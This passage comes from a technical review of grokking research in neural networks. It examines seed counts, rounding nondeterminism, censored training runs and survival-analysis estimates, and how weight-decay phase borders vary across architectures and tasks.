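$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

So a setting at which 45% of networks would grok still produces five failures one time in twenty. With 95% confidence, the researcher can rule out grok rates above 45%, but not lower ones. The same calculation for other numbers of seeds:

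| Seeds, all of which fail | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grok rate still compatible | 95% | 63% | 45% | 26% | 10% | 6% |

One failed run gives almost no information about the grok rate of its cell. In Ootani's sweeps, one task failed in all three seeds at a data fraction of 0.2, but a repeat with ten seeds had three successes. At a true rate of 30%, three seeds would all fail about a third of the time.

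A row of successes is just as uncertain. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a grokking study with ten seeds per main experiment, gives exact intervals next to its claims about "100% of runs". Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and 28 out of 30 with anything from 78% to 99%. (These intervals are two-sided, which makes them slightly wider than the one-sided limits in the table.)

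Ootani treats differences in success rate below about 30 percentage points between two cells as noise when each cell has ten seeds. I think this threshold is too low for success rates near 50%, because two settings with the same true rate of 50% will differ by three or more successes out of ten about a quarter of the time.

The grok rate also depends on what counts as success. Ootani uses each run's highest held-out accuracy, so a brief lucky spike counts as success. Bi and colleagues require held-out accuracy to average above 98% over 1,000 steps with little fluctuation, which a run is much less likely to achieve by chance.

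### What a seed changes

Four things can differ between two runs with identical settings: the initial weights, the choice of training examples, the order of the minibatches, and the order in which the computer adds numbers. Studies that report "five seeds" or "fifty seeds" vary different items on this list:

| Study | Differs between seeds | Same for all seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa | initial weights | training pairs (full batches, so no batch order) |
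| Kataria's reruns | initial weights | no batch order, because of full batches |
| Bi and colleagues | initial weights, batch order | training pairs |
| Verma | training pairs, initial weights, batch order | none of these three |
| Ootani | training pairs, batch order | initial weights, thread count, device |

Ootani's initial weights never change because every run starts from the same pretrained network.

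These choices affect what a grok rate measures. Four of Manir and Rupa's five two-layer perceptrons grokked, but all five trained on the same 1,882 sums, and another random fifth of the table might have been easier or harder. Bi and colleagues' 50 seeds per cell also share one training set, so the scatter between seeds doesn't include variation due to the choice of training set.

The random choice of training pairs should matter most in small tables. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, which has 55 sums, it determines whether the codes have to line up. With tens of thousands of pairs, most random draws are probably about equally informative.

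### Sums added in a different order

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A processor that divides a long sum among several threads adds the terms in a different order from one that uses a single thread, so the rounding errors differ.

In a July 2026 preprint, Ootani tested whether such differences affect grokking by training the 11,856-weight transformer described earlier on 80 of the 100 sums in addition mod 10. Each seed ran twice, with the same training pairs, batch order and initial weights, and only the computing environment changed. The first test compared one CPU thread with four, and sixteen threads gave exactly the same results as four. The second compared a CPU with a GPU at the same numerical precision.

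| | One thread, then four | CPU, then GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Seeds | 300 | 100 |
| Grokked in the first environment | 74 | 86 |
| Grokked in the second environment | 81 | 85 |
| Grokked only in the first | 21 | 10 |
| Grokked only in the second | 28 | 9 |
| Outcomes that flipped | 49 | 19 |

Rounding affects which seeds grok but has no detectable effect on how many do. Changing the number of threads flipped the outcome for 16% of the seeds. One seed's best held-out accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. The flips nearly cancelled out, with 21 in one direction and 28 in the other. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in grok rate is −6.9 to +2.2 percentage points between thread counts and −7.8 to +9.8 between devices.

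Ootani considers the flip rates in the thread test (16%) and the device test (19%) similar, but I think the two tests differ more than these rates suggest. If the two runs of each seed were unrelated, about 115 of the 300 outcomes would have flipped in the thread test and about 25 of the 100 in the device test. Changing threads therefore produced fewer than half the flips expected from unrelated runs, while changing from CPU to GPU produced about three quarters. Of the 14 seeds that failed on the CPU, 9 grokked on the GPU, so a seed's failure on one device is weak evidence that it will fail on the other.

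One possible explanation is that at a weight decay of 0.01, where only about a quarter of the runs grok, the choice of training pairs largely decides which ones can. The device change may also disturb the calculation more. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two tests used different weight decays.

These results call for caution because they come from a preprint by one independent researcher and cover a single tiny network. Ootani's code and per-seed records are public, so others can check the counts. The number of flips depends on the accuracy cut-off, especially in the device test, where it ranges from 8 to 23 for cut-offs between 60% and 80%. With only 20 held-out sums, one extra correct answer adds five percentage points, so some flips are probably small changes in accuracy near the cut-off. These networks also barely grok in the usual sense, since training accuracy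 is never far ahead of held-out accuracy during the transition. Ootani acknowledges that it is still unknown whether rounding matters as much in larger networks.

### Three results that did not hold up

Ootani ran these tests after nearly drawing three wrong conclusions:

- **A task too hard for the network.** The task ab + cd mod 10 failed in every seed when the network trained on about 8% of the inputs, which looked like a limit on what so small a network can learn.
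- **Threads that prevent grokking.** Changing the thread count seemed to lower the grok rate from 95% to 55%.
- **A GPU that prevents grokking.** The GPU seemed to reach a grok rate of 45%, against 95% on the CPU.

The last two disappeared in the paired tests, whose intervals rule out shifts of 40 or 50 points. Ootani calls the percentages grok rates but also says that each story rested on one seed, which is too few to give a rate. The percentages are probably held-out accuracies, because 95%, 55% and 45% are exactly 19, 11 and 9 correct answers out of 20.

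The first result doesn't fit Ootani's claim that more seeds overturned all three. It already had ten seeds, all of which failed, and it was overturned when the same network learned the task with more training data. Ten failures out of ten are decent evidence about one cell of a phase diagram, but they are no evidence about the cells next to it.

Ootani recommends reporting rates over many seeds, fixing and reporting the thread count and device, and using the same seeds for both sides of a comparison. Sharing seeds takes no extra compute and removes the variation caused by different training pairs and batch orders, so fewer runs are needed to detect a real effect.

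### Where seeds matter most

To find out how much single runs could mislead, Kataria repeated ten of the 384 settings with five seeds each. Kataria reports a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the grokking times divided by their mean) of 8% over the ten settings. The maximum was 18%, for a setting near the memorization border with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001.

Kataria's table contradicts this. In one fast setting (division mod 97, width 512, data fraction 0.97, η = 0.01, λ = 3), the mean is 350 steps and the standard deviation is 238, a variation of 68%, and only 4 of the 5 runs grokked. The setting that supposedly has the maximum of 18% isn't among the ten in the table.

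Part of the 68% probably comes from coarse timing. Many of the means and spreads in the table are consistent with times recorded in multiples of 100 steps. For example, four runs at 200, 200, 300 and 700 steps would give a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of 238. Differences of a few hundred steps hardly matter on a map where runs can last up to 150,000 steps.

The fifth run still hadn't generalized after 150,000 steps, although the network normally needs 350, so slowness alone doesn't explain the failure. Strong weight decay and a high learning rate may have destabilized training, in which case the cell lies near the upper edge of the weight-decay window.

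The slowest of the ten settings averaged 13,120 steps, less than a tenth of the budget, so all ten are far from the border that the step budget creates. The 8% variation therefore describes networks well inside the grokking region, and variation may be much larger near the border. The delays of Manir and Rupa's five transformers, trained on only 20% of the table, had a coefficient of variation of 44%.

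A rough calculation shows how much this scatter blurs a border. Suppose grokking times at one setting are log-normally distributed, with the same spread as those five transformers. For the grok rate to rise from 10% to 90%, the typical grokking time has to fall about threefold, from 1.7 times the budget to 0.6 times. If the time is proportional to 1/λ, as it roughly is near the memorization border, this requires about three times as much weight decay. If the spread were 8%, it would require only about a quarter more weight decay.

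The same scatter spans a much shorter distance along the data axis. Power and colleagues found that near the border, removing one percentage point of data increases the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%, so a threefold change in time corresponds to about three percentage points. A map with data fractions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 could easily miss the blurred band and show a sharp border.

Bi and colleagues measured this blur with a susceptibility that grows with the variance between seeds, and used it as evidence of a phase transition. The susceptibility peaks where some runs have reorganized their internal codes and others have not. A fixed step budget would also produce a peak there, because a cell in which half the runs have finished reorganizing contains two very different kinds of network. The peak therefore confirms that seeds matter most near the border, but it doesn't establish that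 the border is a true phase transition.

A fine grid with one run per cell partly makes up for the missing repeats, because neighbouring cells have almost the same settings. A smooth curve fitted through the ragged edge averages out much of the random variation between runs. Verma's fitted curve of grok rate against weight decay does this explicitly and also gives an interval for the border, which a line drawn between two coloured regions doesn't.

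Seeds can also change a label long after grokking. By epoch 20,000, four of Verma's 20 long-running transformers had lost the ability to generalize, so a phase diagram can depend on when training stops.

### Averages with unfinished runs

Manir and Rupa's two-layer perceptrons had grokking delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps in four runs, and a fifth run had not grokked by step 400,000. The four finished runs have a mean delay of 72,000 steps, which is not close to any run's delay because the mean depends mostly on the 210,000-step run. The mean also excludes the fifth run, which was the slowest.

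The median is more robust. The fifth network's delay is longer than 210,000 steps, so it comes last when the five delays are sorted. The median is therefore 32,000 steps, however long the fifth network would have taken. As long as more than half of the runs finish, we can compute the median without guessing the delays of the unfinished ones.

How a study treats unfinished runs can also reverse a comparison. Manir and Rupa trained eight-layer networks with the same budget. Three grokked, with delays of 24,000, 28,000 and 48,000 steps, and two did not.

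| | Two layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean delay of finished runs | 72,000 | 33,333 |
| Median delay, unfinished runs counted as slowest | 32,000 | 48,000 |
| Mean delay, unfinished runs counted at the budget | 137,200 | 179,200 |

The deeper networks grok more than twice as fast by the mean of the finished runs, but they are slower by the other two measures. Leaving out unfinished runs makes a setting with more of them look faster, because its slowest runs are missing from the average. Five seeds per setting are too few to show which depth is faster, but the first row of means shouldn't be used to argue that the deeper networks are.

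Statisticians call the last measure the restricted mean survival time. It is a valid average of the waiting time within the budget, but it does not estimate the true mean delay. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) measures how long training takes to leave a region of weight space. It points out that when every run at a setting is unfinished, the restricted mean equals the time limit, so a ratio between that setting and another compares the other setting with the limit rather than with an observed time.

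The same work warns about confidence intervals calculated from very few seeds. The bootstrap, a common method, resamples the existing runs with replacement and measures how much the average varies. Three seeds allow only ten distinct samples, so the interval is very coarse.

#### The Kaplan–Meier curve

When runs stop at different times, ranking them no longer works. A run that crashed at step 30,000 shows that its grokking time is longer than that, but not whether it would have beaten a run that took 32,000. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, from survival analysis, uses each run for as long as it lasted. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to programs that search for solutions to logical formulas and often run out of time. It estimates the share of runs that have not finished by time t as

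$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where the t_i are the times at which runs finished, d_i is the number that finished at time t_i, and n_i is the number still running just before it.

Take Manir and Rupa's five two-layer perceptrons and add an imaginary sixth that crashed 30,000 steps after memorizing:

1. At a delay of 20,000, one of six running networks groks, and the share still waiting is 5/6, or 83%.
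2. At 26,000, one of the remaining five groks, and the share falls to 67%.
3. At 30,000 the sixth run crashes. The share stays at 67%, but only three networks are still running.
4. At 32,000, one of those three groks, and the share falls to 44%.
5. At 210,000, one of the last two groks, and the share falls to 22%, where it stays until the budget ends.

The crashed run counts until it crashes, then drops out without counting as a success or a failure. The estimated median is the delay at which the curve first falls to 50% or below, which is again 32,000 steps.

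The method assumes that a run's stopping time is unrelated to how close the run was to grokking. This holds when a run stops because the computer crashed or because it reached a budget fixed in advance. Stopping runs because they look hopeless violates the assumption, since those runs would probably have taken longer to grok than the others.

Grokking times that fall within the budget are also approximate. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017), a survey of the field, calls an event interval-censored when it is known only to have happened within some period, and every grokking time in these studies is interval-censored. The times recorded for Manir and Rupa's five two-layer perceptrons are all multiples of 2,000 steps, so a network with a recorded time of 34,000 probably crossed the threshold between 32,000 and 34,000. This error hardly matters for delays this long.

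#### "Not yet" and "never"

An unfinished run may be slow, or it may have failed permanently. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots that pick up and place objects, treats an attempt that runs out of time as censored, because the robot might still have succeeded. It assigns an infinite completion time to an attempt that ends with a lost object or a safety stop, because more time wouldn't have helped.

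Grokking studies could do the same by treating a network that fits only its training data when the budget ends as one that has not grokked yet, and a network whose training has diverged as one that, for practical purposes, never will. Kataria left the 28 diverged runs out of both the grok rate and the survival model. Without them, 297 of 356 runs grokked, or 83%. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 77%, and the whole difference comes from the region of the phase diagram with high learning rates and low weight decay.

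The most direct way to tell a slow run from a failed one is to keep training it. When Truong and colleagues held the weight norm 30% above normal, some of the 16 seeds had not grokked after 30,000 steps at two of the four learning rates. They describe the median grokking times at those two rates as slight underestimates, which is true only if they left out the unfinished seeds. At least 12 of the 16 seeds grokked in each case, so counting the rest as slowest would have given the exact median. When they repeated the experiment at that norm for up to 160,000 steps, every seed grokked.

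## Which findings hold across tasks and architectures

Most of the maps described so far come from a small network learning one table of arithmetic. There is good evidence that raising weight decay takes other networks, on other tasks, through the same phases in the same order, from memorization through grokking and comprehension to confusion. But the values of weight decay, learning rate and data fraction at the borders between phases vary a lot, even between networks trained with the same recipe.

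### The missing four-layer networks

Manir and Rupa varied the depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay of their networks, and always trained on the same 20% of the addition table mod 97. Most of their perceptrons with two or eight hidden layers grokked, but none of the five with four hidden layers did.

Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need stabilizing. Their eight-layer networks had skip connections, which add the input of each block of layers to its output, and layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. The four-layer networks had neither, and they suggest that these networks got stuck in a memorizing solution.

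Their other results contradict this explanation. They list no memorization time for any of the four-layer networks, and when they reused the set-up to compare activation functions, they concluded that weight decay had prevented the network from memorizing. These five runs therefore belong in the confusion phase of a phase diagram, not the memorization phase. Four-layer perceptrons twice as wide, still without skip connections, grokked in all five seeds with weaker weight decay and a higher learning rate. The failure is therefore specific to one combination of settings rather than general to four-layer networks.

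Depth probably lowers the weight decay that a plain network can tolerate. The signal passes through every layer, so each shrunken layer weakens it further. Halving every weight matrix cuts the output about 16-fold in the two-layer perceptron, which has four matrices including the input codes and the output layer, and about 64-fold in the four-layer perceptron, which has six. Skip connections let the signal bypass the shrunken layers. The eight-layer networks that used them were also wider and used gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

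### The width of the weight-decay window

Manir and Rupa then swept the weight decay of the wider four-layer perceptron, using SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.03 and three seeds per value:

| Weight decay λ | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Mean delay (steps) | | 388,000 | 220,000 | 45,333 | 25,333 | | |

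The range of weight decay (λ) that allows grokking has been called a narrow "Goldilocks" zone, and its upper edge is abrupt. Networks grokked fastest at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.002, they had not fitted their training examples after 60,000 steps, whereas a normal run fits them in about 2,000.

The step budget seems to set the lower edge of the weight-decay window. Multiplying the delay by λ gives 22, 23 and 25 for the three values at which every seed grokked, so the delay is nearly inversely proportional to weight decay. At λ = 0.00005 this rule predicts a delay of about 440,000 steps, slightly more than the budget of 400,000, and one seed in three grokked just within the budget. At λ = 0.00001 it predicts about 2.2 million steps. A larger budget would probably lower this edge without moving the upper one.

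The same sweep on a one-layer transformer, trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, has a lower edge too:

| Weight decay λ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mean delay (steps) | | 202,667 | 35,333 | 44,000 | 65,333 | 24,000 |

The transformer grokked over at least a fiftyfold range of weight decay, including the highest value tested. At weight decays of 0.5 and above, the delays showed no trend, which is not surprising with three seeds and standard deviations of 10,000 to 43,000 steps.

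Manir and Rupa note that the best weight decay for the transformer is 5,000 times the best one for the perceptron. Most of this factor comes from the optimizers. If their SGD applies weight decay in the usual way, as an L2 penalty that momentum amplifies tenfold, the weights shrink by 0.03% per step in the best perceptron and by 0.5% in the best transformer, which is about 17 times as much.

### What "matched" means

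The study's best-known claim is that transformers and perceptrons grok at nearly the same speed once their settings match. Over five seeds, the mean delay was 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the four-layer perceptron, a ratio of 1.11. An earlier estimate of the ratio, made with a poorly tuned transformer, was 2.18.

The "matched" networks had different settings, which suited each one. The transformer used AdamW with λ = 1, and the perceptron used SGD with λ = 0.0005 and a learning rate 30 times higher. After the weight-decay sweep, Manir and Rupa repeated the comparison with five seeds and each network at its best weight decay. The perceptron's delay fell to 26,800 steps, while the transformer's mean was again 50,800. They present the new ratio, 1.90, as definitive.

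The paper attributes the earlier, smaller ratio to the transformer's weight decay being too low. That can't be right, because a badly tuned transformer would have made the gap between it and the perceptron look larger. The gap grew because the perceptron improved. The supposed optimum of λ = 5 looked better than λ = 1 with three seeds, but the advantage vanished with five. The transformer's delays at λ = 5 also have a standard deviation of 38,745 steps, so with five seeds a ratio of 1.90 could easily be chance.

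The comparison shows that, after tuning, both kinds of network can grok this task in a similar number of steps. But they differ in architecture, depth, optimizer, learning rate and weight decay, and the effects of these differences may cancel out. To find out how architecture affects a phase diagram, an experimenter has to keep everything else fixed.

### Activation functions

An activation function is the rule that a unit applies to its input before passing it on. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Manir and Rupa compared the three in four-layer perceptrons at two settings, with five seeds each:

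| Activation | Width 256, η = 0.01, λ = 0.002 | Width 512, η = 0.03, λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 grokked | 5 of 5, mean delay 45,600 steps |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, mean delay 266,000 steps | 5 of 5, mean delay 196,800 steps |
| Tanh | 3 of 5, mean delay 242,667 steps | 2 of 5, mean delay 188,000 steps |

GELU performs worst at the first setting and best at the second. Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to weight decay, which is plausible because the wider GELU network also failed at λ = 0.002. However, the width and learning rate changed too. The difference between 2 and 3 successes out of 5 is not meaningful, so the only solid reversal is GELU's, from no successes to five.

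Each activation function probably has its own phase diagram, with borders in slightly different places. The first setting lies above the upper edge of GELU's window but apparently inside the window for some ReLU and tanh runs. If so, a ranking of activation functions at a single setting mostly reflects how far that setting is from each network's borders. Comparing the borders would be more informative, but it requires a sweep for every activation function.

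### One recipe, several architectures

In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma came much closer to isolating architecture by training all the networks with the same AdamW recipe. Besides transformers, Verma tested a four-layer perceptron, an LSTM and a Mamba network. An LSTM reads symbols one at a time and carries a memory forward, and Mamba is a newer design that also works without attention. Verma trained these three on addition mod 97 at seven weight decay strengths, with ten seeds at each, for 10,000 epochs. The transformer figures come from the two sweeps described earlier, one on addition and one that pooled four operations.

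| Network | Weights | Lower edge (λ) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, four operations pooled | 0.82 million | 0.0077 | 0.0056 to 0.0106 |
| Small transformer, addition only | 0.82 million | 0.0158 | 0.0109 to 0.0200 |
| Larger transformer, four operations pooled | 19 million | 0.0128 | 0.0076 to 0.0194 |
| Mamba | 0.96 million | 0.0144 | 0.0106 to 0.0159 |
| LSTM | 7.7 million | 0.0365 | 0.0299 to 0.0473 |
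| Perceptron, width 512 | not stated | 0.0511 | 0.0495 to 0.0591 |

Every architecture went through the phases in the same order, from almost no grokking to reliable grokking as weight decay rose, but the boundary fell at different values. The perceptron needed about three times as much weight decay as the small transformer on addition, and almost seven times as much as the pooled estimate. Verma advises recalibrating weight decay for each architecture.

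These edges also depend on the training budget, which was 10,000 epochs, or about 92,000 steps. If grokking time is inversely proportional to weight decay, a network whose edge is three times higher groks about three times more slowly at the same decay. The table may therefore rank the networks by how fast they grok, and more training should lower every entry. The strongest decay in these sweeps was 0.07, so they don't show where the upper edges of the LSTM, Mamba and perceptron lie.

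The perceptron, which was slightly ahead in Manir and Rupa's comparison, is the slowest network here. The two results are compatible because one study tuned each network with its own optimizer and the other kept the optimizer fixed. Together, they show that neither perceptrons nor transformers consistently grok faster.

Training settings can affect grokking more than architecture does. All ten of Verma's perceptrons grokked at λ = 0.07, but fewer than 60% of the runs in Kataria's grid did at λ = 0.1, although they also used perceptrons and AdamW. Kataria's runs used full batches and several data fractions and learning rates, and these differences moved the border for grokking further than replacing attention with an LSTM did.

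### Multiplication is addition in disguise

Manir and Rupa also replaced addition with multiplication mod 97, leaving out pairs containing zero. All ten networks grokked. The transformer took 35,200 steps on average, 1.42 times as many as the perceptron's 24,800. GELU was 3.8 times faster than ReLU, compared with 4.3 times on addition. Because Manir and Rupa regard multiplication as a qualitatively different task, they conclude that the effects are properties of the models and not of addition.

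For these networks, multiplication mod 97 is almost the same task as modular addition. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 mod 97, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents mod 96. For example, 5¹ × 5² = 5³, which is 28 mod 97. The numbers reach the network as arbitrary symbols, so it can't distinguish the multiplication table without zeros from the addition table mod 96 with the numbers renamed. The multiplication experiment is therefore a good check that the results can be repeated, but a weak test of whether they hold for other tasks.

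The activation comparison on multiplication used λ = 0.001, twice the value used on addition. With both GELU and ReLU, the delay was about half as long, as expected if it is inversely proportional to weight decay.

Verma tested four operations in 280 runs, across two sizes of transformer and seven strengths of weight decay. Between 70% and 73% of runs grokked for addition, multiplication and division, but only 49% did for subtraction. The relabelling above turns division into subtraction mod 96, except for the few pairs in which the first number is zero, so two nearly identical tasks differed by more than 20 percentage points. It might matter that 97 is prime while 96 has many divisors, but Verma doesn't test this. With five seeds per combination, the intervals for the four operations' edges also overlap.

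The Mamba results show a similar discrepancy. The lower edge was 0.0144 for addition and 0.0191 for multiplication, and the intervals don't overlap. Either the small differences between the tables matter more than expected, or the intervals are too narrow.

Power and colleagues' permutation tables and Pearce and colleagues' parity task provide a more demanding test because their structure is different. On parity, the outcomes came in the familiar order as weight decay rose, although that experiment used a different kind of decay. Some phases may not appear on a given task, since Power and colleagues never got a network to generalize on x³ + xy² + y.

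### The weight norm in other networks

Manir and Rupa report a weight norm that networks with different architectures may all have to reach before generalizing. They measured the root-mean-square weight, a kind of average weight size, at the moment of grokking. Across five networks of width 512, which included transformers and perceptrons and both GELU and ReLU activations, it averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032.

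The agreement is loose. The values range from 0.0160 to 0.0254, a factor of 1.6, with only one seed per network. Truong and colleagues trained perceptrons at a fixed norm and found that each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the grokking time, so differences of this size matter. Manir and Rupa also report that ReLU took 6.9 times as long as GELU to reach the same norm, but they compared a ReLU run at λ = 0.0005 with a GELU run at λ = 0.001. When both runs use λ = 0.0005, the factor is 3.3.

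Truong and colleagues repeated their own experiment on a one-layer attention model without layer normalization. The table gives median grokking times in steps, with the perceptron's times at the same learning rate of 0.001 for comparison:

| Norm relative to its normal value at grokking | Perceptron | Attention model |
|---|---|---|
| 15% below | 1,492 | 718 |
| Normal | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 15% above | 13,426 | 73,966 |

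Both models generalized at every norm they were held at, and the time they took to generalize grew about exponentially with the norm. The exponent was 15.5 for the attention model and about 7.5 for the perceptron, so each 10% of extra norm multiplied the time by 4.7 for the attention model and 2.1 for the perceptron.

Layer normalization changes the result. It rescales the numbers inside the network after each stage, so multiplying the earlier weights by a constant has almost no effect on the output. In the attention model with layer normalization, the total norm at grokking drifted with the data fraction and the learning rate. Only the norm of the unembedding, the last matrix that turns internal codes into scores for each answer, stayed nearly constant. Holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two.

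This limits how widely the norm account applies, because the transformers of Manir and Rupa, of Verma, and of Song and Ye all contain normalization layers. The clearest evidence that the norm controls grokking time comes from networks unlike most of those in the phase diagrams. Normalization also makes the agreement between Manir and Rupa's transformers and perceptrons harder to interpret, because the total norm of a normalized transformer is partly arbitrary.

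Truong and colleagues also tested sparse parity, which lacks the wave patterns of modular arithmetic. In sparse parity, the answer depends on a few relevant bits among many irrelevant ones. Perceptrons grokked this task too. A fourfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time about fourfold but the norm at grokking by only about 3%. Weight decay again set the norm, but unlike on addition, the norm also shifted with the amount of training data.

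On parity, holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker weight decay. Truong and colleagues treat this as a difference between the tasks, because they believe that no value of weight decay brings a network to such high norms on addition. They base this on runs with a weight decay of at least 1, so the difference may be smaller than they think.

### Network size as an axis

Song and Ye mapped how transformers trained on modular division behave across widths from 10 to 1,000 and different moduli. Very small networks fail to fit even the training examples. Larger ones generalize without delay, and still larger ones memorize first and generalize later.

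A network can generalize without a delay even when it is big enough to memorize its training answers. Song and Ye measured how much their networks could store by training them on random answers, and found about 0.785 bits per weight. Half the division table mod 107 contains 5,671 answers of 6.8 bits each, so about 49,000 weights should be enough to store it. Yet at a width of 62, or about 137,000 weights, at least one seed in ten still generalized without any delay, because generalizing was faster than memorizing.

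Their definition of grokking is much wider than Liu and colleagues' definition, because a network size counts as grokking if every seed has some delay, even a single epoch. At modulus 107, all ten seeds had a delay at width 64, and the shortest was one epoch, or 12 steps. Song and Ye later retested 24 cells of the map, and the shortest delay in a cell was never more than 16 epochs, about 300 steps. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the fastest run in each of those cells would count as comprehension, so comprehension on one map can be grokking on the other.

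The way training accuracy was measured also biases the results towards finding no delay between memorization and generalization. Training accuracy was measured with dropout on, which lowers the score, while held-out accuracy was measured with dropout off. When the answers were random, measuring training accuracy with dropout off made memorization appear two to fourteen times faster. The region of immediate generalization would probably shrink if both accuracies were measured the same way.

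#### Where the prediction fails

Song and Ye predict that delays begin at the size where memorizing random answers takes as long as generalizing. For ten moduli from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes followed almost the same order (rank correlation 0.988), but the predictions were typically 48% too large. When every measurement used the same 99% accuracy threshold, the predicted sizes were about twice the observed ones.

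They then repeated the experiment at seven strengths of weight decay and six moduli. Both the crossing and the start of the delays could be located in only 19 of the 42 combinations:

| Weight decay λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable moduli, out of 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Median ratio of predicted to observed size | 3.8 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | |

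The ratio changes about threefold over the sweep. Adding the crossing point to a simple formula that already contained the modulus and the weight decay did not improve it. There was even less evidence for other changes, with 6 usable cases out of 25 for learning rate and only 2 for depth. Song and Ye say that quantitative predictions need a new calibration for each training set-up. The competition between memorizing and generalizing may still be the right explanation, but so far it predicts only the order of the sizes, not their values.

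Whether grokking disappears at large moduli also depends on how it is defined. At modulus 199, no network size had a delay in all ten seeds, but 30 of the 190 runs had one. Grokking still occurred, though less consistently. If every seed must show a delay, the grokking region also shrinks as seeds are added. When Song and Ye used only five seeds per cell, 76 of the 1,736 cells on their map changed label.

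Other studies support the direction of the size effect. Tian and colleagues found that comprehension became more common when they halved the layers, heads and width of their transformer. Estimates of the speedup differ, however. In Song and Ye's fit, the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 1.11. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the weights, so it should make generalization almost five times faster. In Kataria's perceptrons, doubling the width made it only 1.2 times faster.

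Model size may also change the upper limit of the weight-decay window, since Verma's 85-million-parameter transformer collapsed at λ = 1, where the small transformer grokked reliably.

### Images, text and random answers

On natural data, researchers have mostly had to induce grokking by using small training sets and enlarging the initial weights, as Liu and colleagues did on handwritten digits and molecules. In their phase diagram for the digits, memorization occurred at low learning rates, whereas in the toy models it occurred at high ones. An engineer who trains an image classifier with standard initial weights and plenty of data probably won't find a large grokking region.

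The weight norm is also a less reliable guide on such data. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha found in 2024 that networks grokked on MNIST and on IMDb film reviews outside the expected range of norms. Some grokked without weight decay while their norm was rising. Truong and colleagues also report that in 2025 Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau produced grokking by regularizing towards sparse or low-rank weights instead of small ones. A phase diagram for such a network might need an axis for the strength of that penalty instead of weight decay.

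Random answers are the extreme case of corrupted labels. With no rule to learn, a network can only memorize or fail to fit, so a phase diagram has only two of the four phases, memorization and confusion. Song and Ye trained 4,400 networks on random answers, and 1,076 of them had not fitted their answers after 5,000 epochs. The networks that did were filled to at most about half their capacity, by Song and Ye's measure. If their fitted formula held at full capacity, memorizing would take about 800,000 epochs. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that the border between memorization and confusion also depends on how long training runs.

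The table sets out how far each of the main findings carried over:

| Finding | Where researchers tested it | Did the direction hold? | Did the number hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight decay turns memorization into generalization | Transformers, perceptrons, LSTM and Mamba on arithmetic; perceptrons on parity | Yes | No. Verma's lower edges run from 0.008 to 0.05 |
| Too much weight decay prevents fitting | Transformers and perceptrons on arithmetic; perceptrons on digits | Yes, where the sweep went far enough | No. It fails at 0.002 with SGD in Manir and Rupa's four-layer perceptrons and at 10 with AdamW in Verma's transformers |
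| Delay is inversely proportional to weight decay | Perceptrons and transformers on arithmetic | Yes | Nearly, where delays are long; Kataria's fitted exponent is −0.64 |
| More data shortens grokking time | Perceptrons on addition and division; transformers on permutations | Yes | Kataria's exponents agree between the two operations (−1.95 and −2.12), but transformers near the border have a much steeper curve |
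| Memorization lies at high learning rates | Toy models; perceptrons on digits | No, it reversed on digits | No |
| Perceptrons grok faster than transformers | Addition and multiplication mod 97 | No, it depends on the optimizer | No |
| GELU groks faster than ReLU | Four-layer perceptrons on addition and multiplication | Only when weight decay was weak enough for GELU to fit | Yes, about fourfold on both, though the tasks are nearly identical |
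| A higher weight norm slows grokking | Perceptrons and attention models on addition; perceptrons on parity | Yes without layer normalization, only weakly with it | No. 10% more norm costs a factor of 2.1 or 4.7 in Truong and colleagues' two models |
| Larger networks are more likely to generalize late | Transformers on division, addition and powers | Yes | No. Song and Ye's predicted size is 1.4 to 4.6 times too large, depending on weight decay |
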